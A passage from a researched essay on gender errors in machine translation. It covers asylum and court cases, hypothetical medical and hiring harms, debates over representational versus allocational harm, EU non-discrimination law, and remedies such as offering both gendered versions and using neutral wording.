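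The physicians' task differed from hospital practice in some ways. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences that were hard to translate. They also told participants to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made some physicians more willing to hand over a doubtful text. The translations date from 2023 or earlier, and current systems probably make fewer medical errors, but the physicians still cannot read Chinese.

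Experiments on gender errors might find even lower detection rates, because the wrong form in Spanish can differ from the right one by a single letter, and an English "he" seldom sounds strange. The closest evidence is the Spanish text about Emer Cooke, in which some professional translators left the masculine title in place although they could read both languages.

### Asylum decisions

Asylum officials often compare what an applicant wrote with what the applicant later says, so a small translation error can look like a lie. The closest documented case to a gender error affecting a decision involved a human interpreter, not software.

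Satnam Singh, an Indian citizen, applied for asylum in the United States and testified in Punjabi. The English version of his testimony sometimes referred to the doctor who had treated him as "he", although other evidence showed that the doctor was a woman. The immigration judge treated this as a sign of dishonesty. The judge also thought that Singh had inconsistently claimed to have had two doctors, and denied his applications. The Board of Immigration Appeals upheld the decision.

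In *Singh v. Sessions* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sent the case back. It found that Singh had "expressly and repeatedly described the doctor as female" and that the translator had probably introduced the masculine pronoun. Punjabi uses the same pronouns for men and women, although its verbs often show gender, so an interpreter working into English has to choose a pronoun much as translation software does.

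In this case, the harm arose because the judge noticed the error but blamed Singh for it instead of the translation. A wrong gender that goes unnoticed misleads people about the person described, but one that creates a contradiction can make the speaker seem dishonest.

The error misgendered the doctor, who was a woman, but harmed the applicant, a man who nearly lost his case. Counting how often software misgenders women would therefore not show how many women or men such errors harm. The ruling doesn't establish that the pronoun alone caused the denial, since the judge relied on other supposed inconsistencies.

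Officials still judge people's credibility from doubtful translations. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) considered the case of Perez-Ramos, an Indigenous woman who speaks only Mam, a Mayan language. Her hearing needed one interpreter between English and Spanish and another between Spanish and Mam. The Board of Immigration Appeals had counted a one-word discrepancy against her credibility. The court thought a mistranslation might have caused the discrepancy, and found the board's reliance on it especially inappropriate because she had other evidence to support her account.

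Another documented case involves automated translation of a pronoun, but not gender. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had denied because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers she went through a particular event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 532*, an automated translation tool had allegedly changed "I" to "we". The Lowy Institute appears to mention the same case, not a second one.

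A gender error could have the same effect. Suppose a woman writes in Dari that a neighbour hid her, and the software calls the neighbour "he". At the interview she says that the neighbour was a woman. The official now has two different accounts, and the woman can't explain the difference because she can't read the English translation. Each step in this hypothetical example resembles something that happened in the Singh or Pashto case.

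Ariel Koren, founder of the translation network Respond Crisis Translation, has described other errors by translation apps. In one, which Futurism retells, a woman fleeing an abusive father called him *mi jefe*, a colloquial Spanish expression for "my dad". The app translated it literally as "my boss", and the authorities denied her claim. The mistake didn't change the man's gender, but it was similarly difficult to detect because a woman could plausibly be fleeing an abusive boss.

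The Japan Times (2023) lists "mixed-up pronouns" among the everyday failures that critics say are damaging asylum cases, but it does not describe a case in which the pronoun's gender mattered. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports that an app badly translated a Brazilian asylum seeker's papers while he was in immigration detention in California. Koren's network mostly hears about translations that have gone wrong, so its examples cannot show how common such errors are.

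Interpreters can sometimes prevent gender errors by asking whether the speaker means a man or a woman. Giustini's *Women's challenges and gender inequality implications* examines concerns about the UK Home Office's use of questionnaires, machine translation and informal language help in place of interpreted interviews for some nationalities. The article is conceptual and doesn't document a gender error, but an applicant who fills in a form with a translation app has no interpreter to ask them that question.

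### Courts, medicine, hiring and benefits

In court, a pronoun can identify who did something. Suppose a Turkish witness writes, "Ayşe and Mehmet were arguing. Then *o* picked up the knife", and has made clear elsewhere that *o* was Ayşe. If the software writes "Then he picked up the knife", an English reader will think it was Mehmet. A court would normally want a human interpreter for important testimony, so the danger is probably greater earlier, when a lawyer or police officer uses software to decide which of several hundred messages deserve a proper translation.

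In medicine, the experiment with physicians shows that doctors may approve harmful translations, but its findings don't extend to gender errors. Many such errors would be harmless, or obvious, as in a letter about "his" ovarian cyst. An error could be harder to notice in a letter about a blood test. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia below 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre in men and below 120 in women who are not pregnant. If a translated referral calls a woman "he" and gives a result of 125, a doctor who relies on the letter alone could wrongly conclude that she is anaemic. A hospital would usually record her sex separately, so staff would probably catch the mistake.

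Gender errors in translation could also lead to denied insurance claims. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. Of three language tasks, respondents considered the possible harms most severe in machine translation. One concern about healthcare was that a language model might deny an insurance claim because of a "mismatch" between a diagnosis and a person's gender or pronouns. A translation could create such a mismatch by changing the pronouns in a medical report. The insurance example is hypothetical, and the group surveyed was small and mostly white.

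Researchers often use hiring as an example of allocational harm, but here too the evidence for gender errors in translation is hypothetical. Suppose a Turkish professor writes a reference for a woman called Deniz, and the software translates one sentence as "He is the best student I have taught". If the employer prefers men for the job, the error might help her get an interview. But if her CV uses "she", the employer may think that the professor has confused her with someone else or reused a letter written for another student. Because the error could help or hurt her, finding it in the reference doesn't show that she has lost anything.

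Similar mismatches could delay a welfare payment. Public service professionals in Britain often use machine translation without formal training, according to research that Xiao and colleagues cite. In another hypothetical example, an official translates a Hungarian letter confirming that a woman is too ill to work, and the translation refers to "him". The official could reasonably ask for another letter, and the woman might go without the money until it arrived.

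There is no known case in which a gender error by translation software changed the outcome of a court case or an application for asylum, a job, medical treatment or benefits. That doesn't mean such cases are rare, because the people affected would have difficulty discovering them. Singh could challenge the judge's finding because he had a transcript, separate evidence of the doctor's gender and a court that would hear his appeal. A job applicant rejected after an employer reads a translated reference usually gets neither a copy of the translation nor reasons for the rejection.

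## Where the line between the two harms falls

Nobody has yet documented anyone losing a job or a visa because a machine translation used the wrong gender, so the best evidence of allocational harm is the extra time people spend correcting feminine references. But researchers disagree about whether this lost time is an allocational harm. Some class it as representational, and others put it in a category of its own.

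### One finding under three labels

A system might translate sentences with "she" less accurately than sentences with "he". In their 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues classed such differences in performance between social groups as representational harm, along with demeaning language and text that misstates how common a group is. They did so partly for convenience, because they mainly wanted to know whether a paper dealt with stereotyping, and most of the papers that didn't were too unclear about their aims to sort further.

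A year later, Savoldi and colleagues classed unequal performance as an allocational harm. The European Commission does the same in an online explanation of gender bias in translation tools. It cites Blodgett and colleagues for the distinction between the two harms, although their survey classed unequal performance as representational.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats quality-of-service harm as a separate kind, using a definition from Shelby and others (2023). Ziems, Zhao and colleagues think it can lead to both allocational and representational harm. People whom a language model serves badly at work may earn less, and a group whose language the model handles badly may disappear from its output.

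Some of the confusion comes from not specifying whose gender is at issue. Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, count lower accuracy for a social category as allocation bias. On their view, a system that mistranslates "mechanic" when the mechanic is a woman shows both kinds of bias, because it performs worse for one gender and reinforces a stereotype. But their test compares sentences *about* women with sentences *about* men, while Ziems and colleagues define quality of service by comparing *users*. If a man uses the system to translate an article about a female mechanic, he gets the bad translation even though the error is about a woman.

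A gap in translation accuracy between "she" and "he" shows that women get worse service only if women translate more text about women than men do. That is almost certainly true of biographies, CVs and first-person messages, but it is unclear whether it is true of news articles.

### From misrepresentation to misallocation

Savoldi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that representational harm "can directly imply" allocational harm. They gave the argument in a few lines, with the example of a woman who has to correct her own biography. Spelled out, it goes like this:

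1. Translation software is a resource, because the general public uses it as a service.
2. A user whose translations need more correction gets less from that resource.
3. Feminine references need more correction than masculine ones, and women need feminine references to themselves.
4. So software that misrepresents women also gives women less of a resource.

The argument doesn't depend on a bank or an employer. The woman loses time while correcting the biography, so Blodgett and colleagues' complaint about effects that researchers only imagine doesn't apply.

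One could object that translation software isn't a resource in the relevant sense, because translating for a man takes nothing away from a woman, whereas a bank has to decide who gets a limited amount of money. And if everything useful counts as a resource, every flaw in public software might be an allocational harm, which would make the distinction pointless.

Scarcity isn't part of the usual definition, though, and probably shouldn't be. If a city has plenty of water but supplies one district at low pressure, the people there get less of a resource even if nobody else's supply depends on the low pressure. The worry about the distinction is more serious, but the argument covers only people who get less use out of the software. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men may be just as quick and convenient for a woman who needs a picture of an executive, and its harm would still be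 representational.

One could also doubt that a user who has to correct more has received less of the resource. Both users received a complete translation, and correcting it is extra work for them rather than a smaller share. Texts also need different amounts of correction for reasons unrelated to gender bias. Machine-translated poems, for example, often need a lot.

People use machine translation to save work, so the correction work that remains is a reasonable measure of how much they benefited. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, mention a similar case, in which carmakers run crash tests only with male dummies. A woman who buys such a car gets the same car as a man but has a higher risk of injury. Researchers do have to compare like with like, as Savoldi and colleagues did in 2024 when they had people correct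 the same sentences into both genders. Correction time still leaves out the masculine forms that a woman using the software doesn't notice.

The claim that feminine references need more correction is empirical and could stop being true. The 2024 experiment supports it for one system, three target languages and texts full of gendered words. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) write in *What Triggers my Model?* that translation models continue to show gender bias "with no easy fix", so the claim probably holds for many current systems. But it already fails in some cases. For jobs that people associate with women, TowerInstruct got "he" wrong more often than "she". Someone translating a hospital's staff pages might spend longer correcting references to male nurses, and by the same argument the software would be giving those men less of a resource.

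Even if all its premises are granted, the argument shows only that a single error can cause both harms in some situations, not that the two harms are the same. When a translated news story refers to a female surgeon as a man, a reader who never edits the text loses no time. And if the software company paid every woman for the time she spent on corrections, the women would be no worse off than the men, but the software would still present women as men to everyone who relied on an uncorrected translation.

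### Entrenching a hierarchy or enacting it

Corvi and colleagues distinguish the harms by how a system's output relates to a social hierarchy, which they define as a systematic arrangement of people or groups that gives some of them more power, status, privileges, resources or opportunities than others. A system causes representational harm when its output *entrenches* a harmful hierarchy, as when a chatbot writes "Women make bad mechanics." It causes allocational or quality-of-service harm when its output *enacts* the hierarchy by distributing those goods unequally, for example by ranking women last for a mechanic's job.

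Corvi and colleagues also distinguish effects that occur when a system produces its output from effects that come later. They place entrenchment at the time of output. Unequal service usually happens then too, because the user gets the worse result immediately. Unequal allocation may come later, when a human reviewer acts on the output.

According to Corvi and colleagues, to entrench a hierarchy, a sentence must first bring it to mind, for example by mentioning a group. A question about where local gay people like to meet does this without doing any harm, so the sentence must also do something else, such as present the hierarchy as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or deny that some group exists.

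Their examples are mostly remarks about groups, but translation errors seldom are. "Il meccanico ha detto di aver finito" ("The mechanic said he had finished") makes no claim about women, and a good translator would write the same sentence about a male mechanic. Corvi and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the sentence "Sally is terrible at math". They regard it as a harm to how one individual is characterised, and don't count it as a stereotype about women because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with her gender.

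If that is right, a researcher can't find the harm by studying the Italian sentence alone. They also need the source, which refers to a woman, and enough other translations to show that this keeps happening to women. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they examine particular outputs, not distributions or performance, and expect that their framework would need some adaptation to cover those. For translation, the adaptation would have to be substantial, because under-representation depends largely on how often something happens.

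Chien and Danks define representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could injure a person. They argue that most definitions point to behaviour, such as stereotyping or incitement to violence, which they consider only a symptom of the harm. In their example, an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant gets the money and so suffers no allocational harm, but suffers a representational harm if the label is wrong and leads them to think less of themselves.

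To measure such changes, Chien and Danks suggest adapting questionnaires that psychologists already use, such as scales for social anxiety or regret about decisions. They concede that software companies could hardly ask users to fill one in after every interaction. Researchers would often have to go back to observing behaviour, this time as indirect evidence of what people think and feel.

Corvi and colleagues describe Chien and Danks's approach as complementary to their own because it classifies effects on people, while theirs classifies outputs. The two approaches still require very different evidence of harm. If entrenchment happens as soon as the software produces a sentence, representational harm is easy to find, but it is hard to say what observation could show that a sentence had entrenched nothing. Chien and Danks's account is easier to test. Nobody has tested it on readers of machine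 translation, however, so by their standard this harm is plausible but still unproven.

### Five test cases

The table applies three criteria to five cases. The biography is Savoldi and colleagues' own example. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Translation as a resource (Savoldi and colleagues) | Entrenching or enacting (Corvi and colleagues) | Changed thoughts and feelings (Chien and Danks) |
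|---|---|---|---|
| A woman corrects her biography before anyone else sees it | Allocational: she gets less from the software | Service harm, and arguably representational harm too | Representational only if it affects how she thinks or feels |
| A translated article makes a female mechanic male | Representational, and allocational if a user has to fix it | Representational, if the error belongs to a pattern | Representational if readers' beliefs change in a harmful way |
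| A woman gets an interview because software made her CV masculine | Poor service, but no lost opportunity for her | The employer enacts a hierarchy, at other women's expense | Representational only if someone comes to think or feel worse |
| Nobody reads a misgendered text | No harm, since nobody used the service | Unclear | No harm |
| Software makes a male nurse female | Stereotyping, and allocational if he has to fix it | Representational; unclear whether his extra work counts | Representational if it affects him or readers |

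Nobody disputes that the woman with the biography has lost, say, ten minutes, but there is disagreement about what to call that loss. Chien and Danks would find no representational harm if she sighs and forgets about it, but they would find one, in addition to the lost time, if the tenth such correction leaves her feeling that her profession isn't meant for her.

In the mechanic example, the criteria differ on how much one error matters. A reader who finishes the article believing that a man fixed the engine has a false belief about one person, which may do that person no harm. Chien and Danks point out that an effect too small to matter for an individual may matter across a group. They have job applications in mind, but the same could be true of a thousand articles about mechanics.

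The CV is the most instructive case. Suppose two women with equally good records apply to a firm that prefers men, and translation software makes one CV masculine and leaves the other feminine. The firm interviews the first woman. An auditor who compared the applicants' real genders would see two women, one invited and one not, and no difference between the sexes. Yet the firm chose by gender. The first woman benefited from a translation that misrepresented her, and the second lost out because of a translation that was accurate. So misrepresentation doesn't always cost the person it misrepresents, and a person can suffer an allocational harm without any translation error. (The first woman's luck may not outlast the interview.)

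A company might automatically translate ten thousand customer reviews into Italian for a web page that nobody reads. Corvi and colleagues support conflicting answers about whether these translations are harmful. Under their main definition, a hierarchy becomes entrenched as soon as the output reproduces it, so the translations would already be harmful. But they also argue that the meaning of a system's output depends on a person interpreting it, and nobody interprets these reviews. The second view is more convincing, because a page that nobody reads can't change how anyone sees women. A developer might later train a new system on the page, as Ghosh and Chatterjee fear, but the people harmed would then be those who encountered the new system's translations.

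Errors like the one with the male nurse are well documented. Tilburg University's *An Interdisciplinary Analysis of gender-based discrimination in Translation Technology* reports that in April 2023 Google Translate turned "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into the Dutch "mijn man is kleuterjuf". A *kleuterjuf* is a female teacher, so the translation contradicts itself. Fleisig and Fellbaum would count the teacher and the nurse, like the female mechanic, as cases of both allocation and representational bias.

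Corvi and colleagues' criterion is harder to apply to the male nurse. They count unequal distribution as enactment only if it is "in alignment with" a hierarchy, and a hierarchy that ranks men above women would not normally give a man extra work. One could reply that the same hierarchy also punishes men for doing work regarded as women's. Chien and Danks cite research in which male nurses faced questions about their competence and masculinity. On this fuller description, the nurse's corrections do fit the hierarchy, but so would almost any gender error, so the condition no longer excludes much.

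Researchers can resolve most of the disagreement by stating who loses what. The user, the person described, the reader and a rival applicant can be four different people. The criteria still differ on whether a portrayal can do harm before it has affected anyone.

### How non-binary respondents rated both harms

Very few studies have asked people who might suffer these harms to rate them separately. Dev and colleagues did so in 2021 in their survey of 19 non-binary people. They defined both kinds of harm, let respondents try Google Translate, and asked whether it could cause each one and how severe the harm would be. On the scale, 1 meant no impact on people's lives, 3 a noticeable negative effect and 5 a significant hindrance. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

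| Severity | Representational harm | Allocational harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 15 |

The average rating is 3.7 for representational harm and 3.5 for allocational harm, which is no real difference. If one respondent had given allocational harm a 5 instead of a 1, its average would have been the higher of the two. Respondents mostly agreed that misrepresentation was fairly serious, but their ratings of allocational harm ranged from slight to severe. This could be because the severity of an allocational harm depends on what the translation is for, but with 15 answers the wider spread could easily be chance.

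Their examples suggest the same explanation. For representational harm, one respondent gave the French sentence "Elle et sa femme se sont mariées hier", about a woman marrying her wife. Google Translate produced "she and his wife got married yesterday", apparently because French *sa* doesn't show the possessor's gender and the software defaulted to "his" before "wife". For allocational harm, respondents imagined mistranslated evidence leading to a refused visa or a criminal conviction. They also imagined a doctor prescribing a drug to a non-binary patient who could be pregnant, without asking about pregnancy, because a translation used masculine terms.

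Respondents sometimes mixed the two harms even when given the definitions. When Dev and colleagues asked about allocational harm, some mentioned psychological harm and the loss of "gender euphoria", the joy of having one's gender affirmed. Chien and Danks would call both examples representational. These respondents may have misapplied the definition, or they may have thought of affirmation as something that society distributes unequally, which would put them closer to the critics who want to treat respect as a good to distribute.

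The survey measures what a small group considered possible but doesn't show how often any of it happens. Dev and colleagues saw the survey mainly as a trial of their questions.

### Lacking the words

Some losses fit neither category well. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *hermeneutical injustice* when people can't make sense of an important experience, or can't make others understand it, because their society lacks the concepts. One of Fricker's examples is an American woman who left her job in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted advances. "Sexual harassment" was not yet an established term. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she wrote that she had left for personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down.

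In *Machine translation and gender bias*, a conference paper on EU non-discrimination law, Lukkari and Sarkar (2025) add hermeneutical harm to representational and allocational harm. An example from the survey by Dev and colleagues shows what this third category could cover. One respondent explained that *kathoey* is a common and accepted word for trans people in Thailand, but that its English translation, "ladyboy", is offensive. Machine translation may therefore turn a Thai speaker's neutral description of themselves into an offensive one.

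Such cases may need a new category. Respondents also mentioned the gender-neutral pronouns *hen* in Swedish and *hän* in Finnish, which software often translates as "him" or "her" even though English has "they". Under-representation already describes that problem. *Kathoey*, however, has no close English equivalent, and even a careful human translator would have to add an explanation. A reader who thinks no less of trans people and denies the writer nothing might still not understand what the writer meant, and neither of the standard categories covers this. But since part of the gap lies in English, it is less clear how much of the harm the software causes.

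In *Feminist Linguistic Justice and Machine Translation*, Song and Backelandt argue that people have a "representational interest" in not suffering discrimination at the level of language itself, and that gender bias in large language models violates this interest. On this view, the bias can be wrong even if no questionnaire shows a change in readers' beliefs. The view resembles relational equality in that respect, but Song and Backelandt also stress that language models are becoming an environment in which people learn, which suggests that they care about effects as well.

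### What EU equality law can reach

The classification matters in law, even though EU non-discrimination law doesn't use these categories. Weerts and colleagues explain that a court looks for less favourable treatment or a particular disadvantage, connected to a protected characteristic such as sex, in an area that the law covers. *Direct* discrimination means treating someone worse on grounds of sex, and the law allows very few excuses for it. *Indirect* discrimination means applying a rule that seems neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice found this kind of disadvantage in a Greek rule requiring police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall. An organisation can defend such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

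Employment has the widest protection. Weerts and colleagues discuss a résumé-sorting program that Amazon developed, which marked applicants down for mentioning, for example, a women's chess team. Amazon says it never used the program, but if a company had used it in the EU, the law would clearly have applied. *Gender equality and artificial intelligence in Europe* concludes that discrimination in recruitment should in principle be no different when a company uses an algorithm. So the woman who was denied an interview because of her accurately translated CV would have a claim against the firm that preferred men, if she could prove it.

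A woman who misses out on a job because of a translation error would have a harder case. Suppose an employer turns her down because her CV calls her "she" and a machine-translated reference calls her "he". Because the employer hasn't rejected her for being a woman, she would have to argue that relying on machine-translated references puts women at a particular disadvantage. The employer could then try to justify the practice.

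The law also prohibits discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services. It is unsettled whether a service that works worse for women counts as unequal access. Weerts and colleagues think there is a good argument that it does, although they found little case law. They point to *Maniero*, a case about scholarships in which an adviser to the Court interpreted access to education broadly enough to include being able to borrow or buy books. By analogy, a woman who has to correct half of a translation service's output has less access to the service than a man who can use the output as it is.

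A translation user would still need evidence. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted her experience, together with research on face recognition, as enough to presume indirect racial discrimination, so the university had to prove that it had not broken the law. A translation user could try to combine her own corrections with the 2024 timing experiment in the same way. It is hard to predict how large the gap would have to be, because the Court has never set a general threshold. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the Court did not think the difference looked considerable.

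If the burden of proof moved to the developer, the developer might argue that the most probable translation is also the most accurate. The user could reply that offering both genders would serve the same aim with less discrimination, and that the law requires the less discriminatory means when one is available. The developer also could not comply by making masculine translations worse until both sexes had equal work to do, because the Court has held that people at a disadvantage must receive the advantages the favoured group already has.

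A court might be less sympathetic to a male nurse. In *YS v NK*, an adviser to the Court considered a pension cut that might have affected more men than women. She reasoned that any such effect would come from men's higher pay and greater share of management jobs, and that the cut did not make the existing inequality worse. Weerts and colleagues infer that the law should be most concerned with practices that reinforce inequality between groups. This is close to Corvi and colleagues' idea of alignment with a hierarchy, and both have the awkward result that harm to a man whom the software has stereotyped might count for less.

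EU rules against sex discrimination mostly do not cover portrayal by itself. The directive on goods and services makes exceptions for the media, advertising and education. If a news site's automatic translation refers to a female mechanic as a man, she has not been refused a job and probably was not using the service herself, so she would have little basis for a claim under these rules.

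## Which harm each remedy reduces

EU equality law mostly doesn't cover translations that only misrepresent someone, but developers can change the software. Comparing their remedies also shows whether the distinction between representational and allocational harm matters in practice. If a remedy reduces one harm but not the other, a developer has to know which harm a product causes before choosing a remedy.

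### Showing both versions

Before December 2018, Google Translate translated the Turkish "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor". Since then it has also offered "She is a doctor". *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) explains how the first version of this feature worked. A classifier detected whether a Turkish sentence left gender open, which Google estimated was true of about 10% of Turkish queries. Checking for pronouns would not have been enough, because "Biliyor mu?" has no pronoun and can mean either "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" If the gender was open, the system translated the sentence three times, once with a marker requesting feminine forms, once with a marker requesting masculine forms, and once with no marker. It showed the two gendered versions only if gender was the only difference between them. If one had "really" where the other had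 "actually", the user saw a single default translation.

Because of this caution, about 40 of every 100 eligible sentences still came out with one gender. Google replaced the method in April 2020. According to Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, the new system translates the sentence once, checks whether the English has a gender that the source lacks, and then has a second model rewrite it with the other gender. Google measured the improvement as

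$$\text{bias reduction} = \frac{b_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}}$$

where *b* is how often the system makes a gender choice that the source doesn't specify. A fall from 90% to 45% is therefore a reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the reduction rose from 60% with the first method to 95% with the second, and for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian it was at least 90%. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

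The measure counts a sentence as repaired once the software shows both the feminine and masculine versions. For someone writing about herself, showing both versions nearly does repair the sentence. If the software offered both versions of her biography, the researcher from Turin could choose the feminine one without changing a word. She and her male colleague would each have to choose a version of every sentence. If each choice took three seconds (a figure assumed for illustration), 250 sentences would take each of them about 12 minutes, but the average gap of 79 minutes between feminine and masculine corrections would mostly disappear.

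The feature doesn't yet do this for whole biographies. According to Google's help page, it offers both versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. The limited coverage drew criticism from the start. Slator, a translation industry news site, quoted the researcher Eva Vanmassenhove, who pointed out that "I am a nurse" would still be translated as feminine in French and Spanish, and "I am a surgeon" as masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was translated as masculine and "I am a beautiful surgeon" as feminine. Google added English-to-Spanish sentences in 2020.

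A reader who sees "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor" side by side learns that the software couldn't determine the doctor's gender. In the earlier example of 100 doctors, the reader's confidence that a particular doctor is a man should fall from over 99% to 60%. Seeing both translations doesn't help a hotel receptionist decide how to greet the doctor, although the receptionist at least knows that the choice is a guess.

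People who have become used to seeing two gendered translations may trust a single "he" more than they did before, even if the system failed to produce an alternative. Google now displays a message that gender-specific translations "are limited" when it may be showing only one of several possible genders.

Showing both feminine and masculine translations can also prevent an allocational harm, but only if both reach the person making the decision. An employer who sees both versions of a Turkish reference for Deniz has no reason to hold a pronoun against her. If someone pastes only the "he" version into an email, the employer could still do so. Neither version fits a non-binary applicant. In 2018 Johnson wrote that Google planned to address non-binary gender, but the help page still mentions only feminine and masculine translations.

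### A choice for each person

Two versions are not enough for "The secretary was angry with the boss" if the secretary is a woman and the boss is a man. Garg and colleagues point out that earlier methods made everyone in the sentence masculine or everyone feminine. Their model instead writes a single Spanish sentence with the alternatives inside it:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

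Picking freely from three pairs would give eight sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as "El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe". The model therefore also has to learn that the first two pairs belong to the secretary and the third to the boss. Garg and colleagues add a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P_i$$

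Here *k* is the number of pairs, λ sets how much the new term counts, and $P_i$ is the share of the model's attention on the correct English word when it produces pair *i*. Before weighting, the penalty for the pair *enojado / enojada* is 0.11 if 90% of the attention is on "secretary" when the model writes it, and 2.3 if only 10% is. An interface can then give the user one switch for the secretary and one for the boss, without the software writing out every combination.

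Garg and colleagues tested the model on translation from English into six languages, using sentences that needed alternatives and sentences that didn't. Depending on the language, it offered alternatives for 77% to 94% of the sentences that needed them. Of the sentences for which it offered alternatives, 81% to 94% needed them. It linked at least 91% of the pairs to the right person. In Spanish, the gap between masculine and feminine BLEU scores fell from 10.4 points to 1.0. Ordinary translation quality fell by at most 0.7 points.

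The pairs were less accurate. In Spanish, the model reproduced only about two-thirds of the pairs in the human translations. A related system that started from the human translation, and therefore had the same wording, recovered 93%, so some of the missing pairs may be harmless differences in wording.

Garg and colleagues say that a single default translation causes representational harm, by reflecting stereotypes, and quality-of-service harm, by failing users who need another form. Their remedy, which lets users choose between forms, is better suited to reducing the second harm. They didn't test it on users, and differences in BLEU scores are a poor guide to correction time, but a writer who can switch forms clearly has less to type. The representational benefit depends on someone choosing a form. A news site that translates thousands of articles automatically needs one text of each. When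 Garg and colleagues needed one text to test general quality, they kept whichever form in each pair the model gave the higher probability. A site that did the same would publish much the same masculine defaults as before.

A translation service can also ask the writer which gender is meant. DeepL's *Clarify*, a feature for translation between English and German, finds ambiguous passages and asks the user what they mean. DeepL says that answering requires no language expertise. The questions cover gender-specific references, according to heise online's *DeepL*, which adds that the feature is for paying customers. It suits a writer who knows a colleague's gender but doesn't realize that the translation depends on it. It is little use to a reader who receives a text about a stranger, since the reader doesn't know the stranger's gender either.

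### Neutral wording

Neutral wording avoids the choice between "he" and "she". If the interpreter in Satnam Singh's asylum case had said "the doctor" every time instead of "he", the judge would have had no contradiction about gender to hold against Singh. But the English would also have omitted Singh's statement that the doctor was a woman. Neutral wording can therefore protect an applicant from an allocational harm while making a female doctor less visible.

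*FairQE* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in automatic scores of translation quality, proposes a sensible rule for when neutral wording is acceptable. It treats feminine, masculine and neutral translations as valid if the source leaves gender open, but requires the translation to match any gender the source states.

Hindi translations often break the second half of this rule even though no one asked for neutral wording. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (Savi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "She completed the project", which can become *usne project pura kiya*. *Usne* can mean "he" or "she", and the verb in this kind of past-tense sentence agrees with *project*, a masculine noun in Hindi. The translation is good Hindi, but the reader can't tell that a woman completed the project.

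Savi and colleagues tested translations of 15,750 English sentences that gave a person's gender. According to an automatic check, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, kept the gender recoverable in 11% of its translations, and Sarvam, an Indian system, in 16%. The check agreed with human labels only 84% of the time, but two people fluent in Hindi judged 150 examples and found a similar rate, 10.3%. They rated the translations' fluency 4.36 out of 5 on average.

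This construction hides the gender of men as well as women, so it isn't necessarily biased. It also adds no false information. But readers may fill in the gender themselves, and if they assume that engineers are men, they will overlook only the female engineers.

Neutral wording may make the service more equal for writers without making it better. A woman who wants *ricercatrice* in her Italian biography would have to add it herself, as would a man who wants *ricercatore*. A non-binary writer would benefit more, because they would have no gendered words to remove. These benefits depend on the software producing neutral text when it should, but the open models that Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested often used gendered words even after correctly identifying that a sentence needed neutral ones.

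### Instructions and context

An easy remedy would be to tell a language model to preserve gender. When Savi and colleagues gave Sarvam this explicit instruction, its accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.4% on their whole set of 37,345 sentences but fell from 16.0% to 14.6% on the sentences that stated a gender. The improvement therefore came from the sentences that stated no gender, where the instruction was least needed.

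Generating five candidate translations and choosing among them worked better. One method favoured candidates without constructions that hide gender. In the human evaluation, it raised the share of translations that preserved gender by 8.3 percentage points, with almost no loss of fluency. A more forceful method let the model add *mahila* ("woman") or *purush* ("man"), as in *us mahila ne project pura kiya*, "that woman completed the project". The share that preserved gender rose from 10.3% to 81.3%, but fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37.

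Fluency fell by only 0.09 points in simple sentences with an explicit gender, but by 1.9 points in sentences where the gender became clear later. A translator could reasonably use the added words in the first kind of sentence and not in the second. The awkward sentences may also give the writer more to correct, so this remedy can restore a woman to the text while making the service somewhat worse.

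An instruction can preserve a gender stated in the source, but a gender the source leaves out has to come from context. A note such as "The author is a woman" may correct the first-person forms in a biography, but it won't help with a colleague whom the biography mentions. Google has made it easier to add context. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) announced an "ask" button in the Translate app, available first in the United States and India, that lets users ask about their particular situation. Yao notes that users can add context and receive alternatives. The February announcement is about tone and idiom, not gender, and a writer who doesn't know that the Italian translation depends on her colleague's gender has no reason to use the button.

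A reader who has the original text could instead ask a chatbot whether the Turkish says that the doctor is a man. The reader doesn't need to know Turkish or anything about the doctor, but has to doubt the "he" in the translation first, and the chatbot has to answer correctly.

### Balanced totals and whose neutrality

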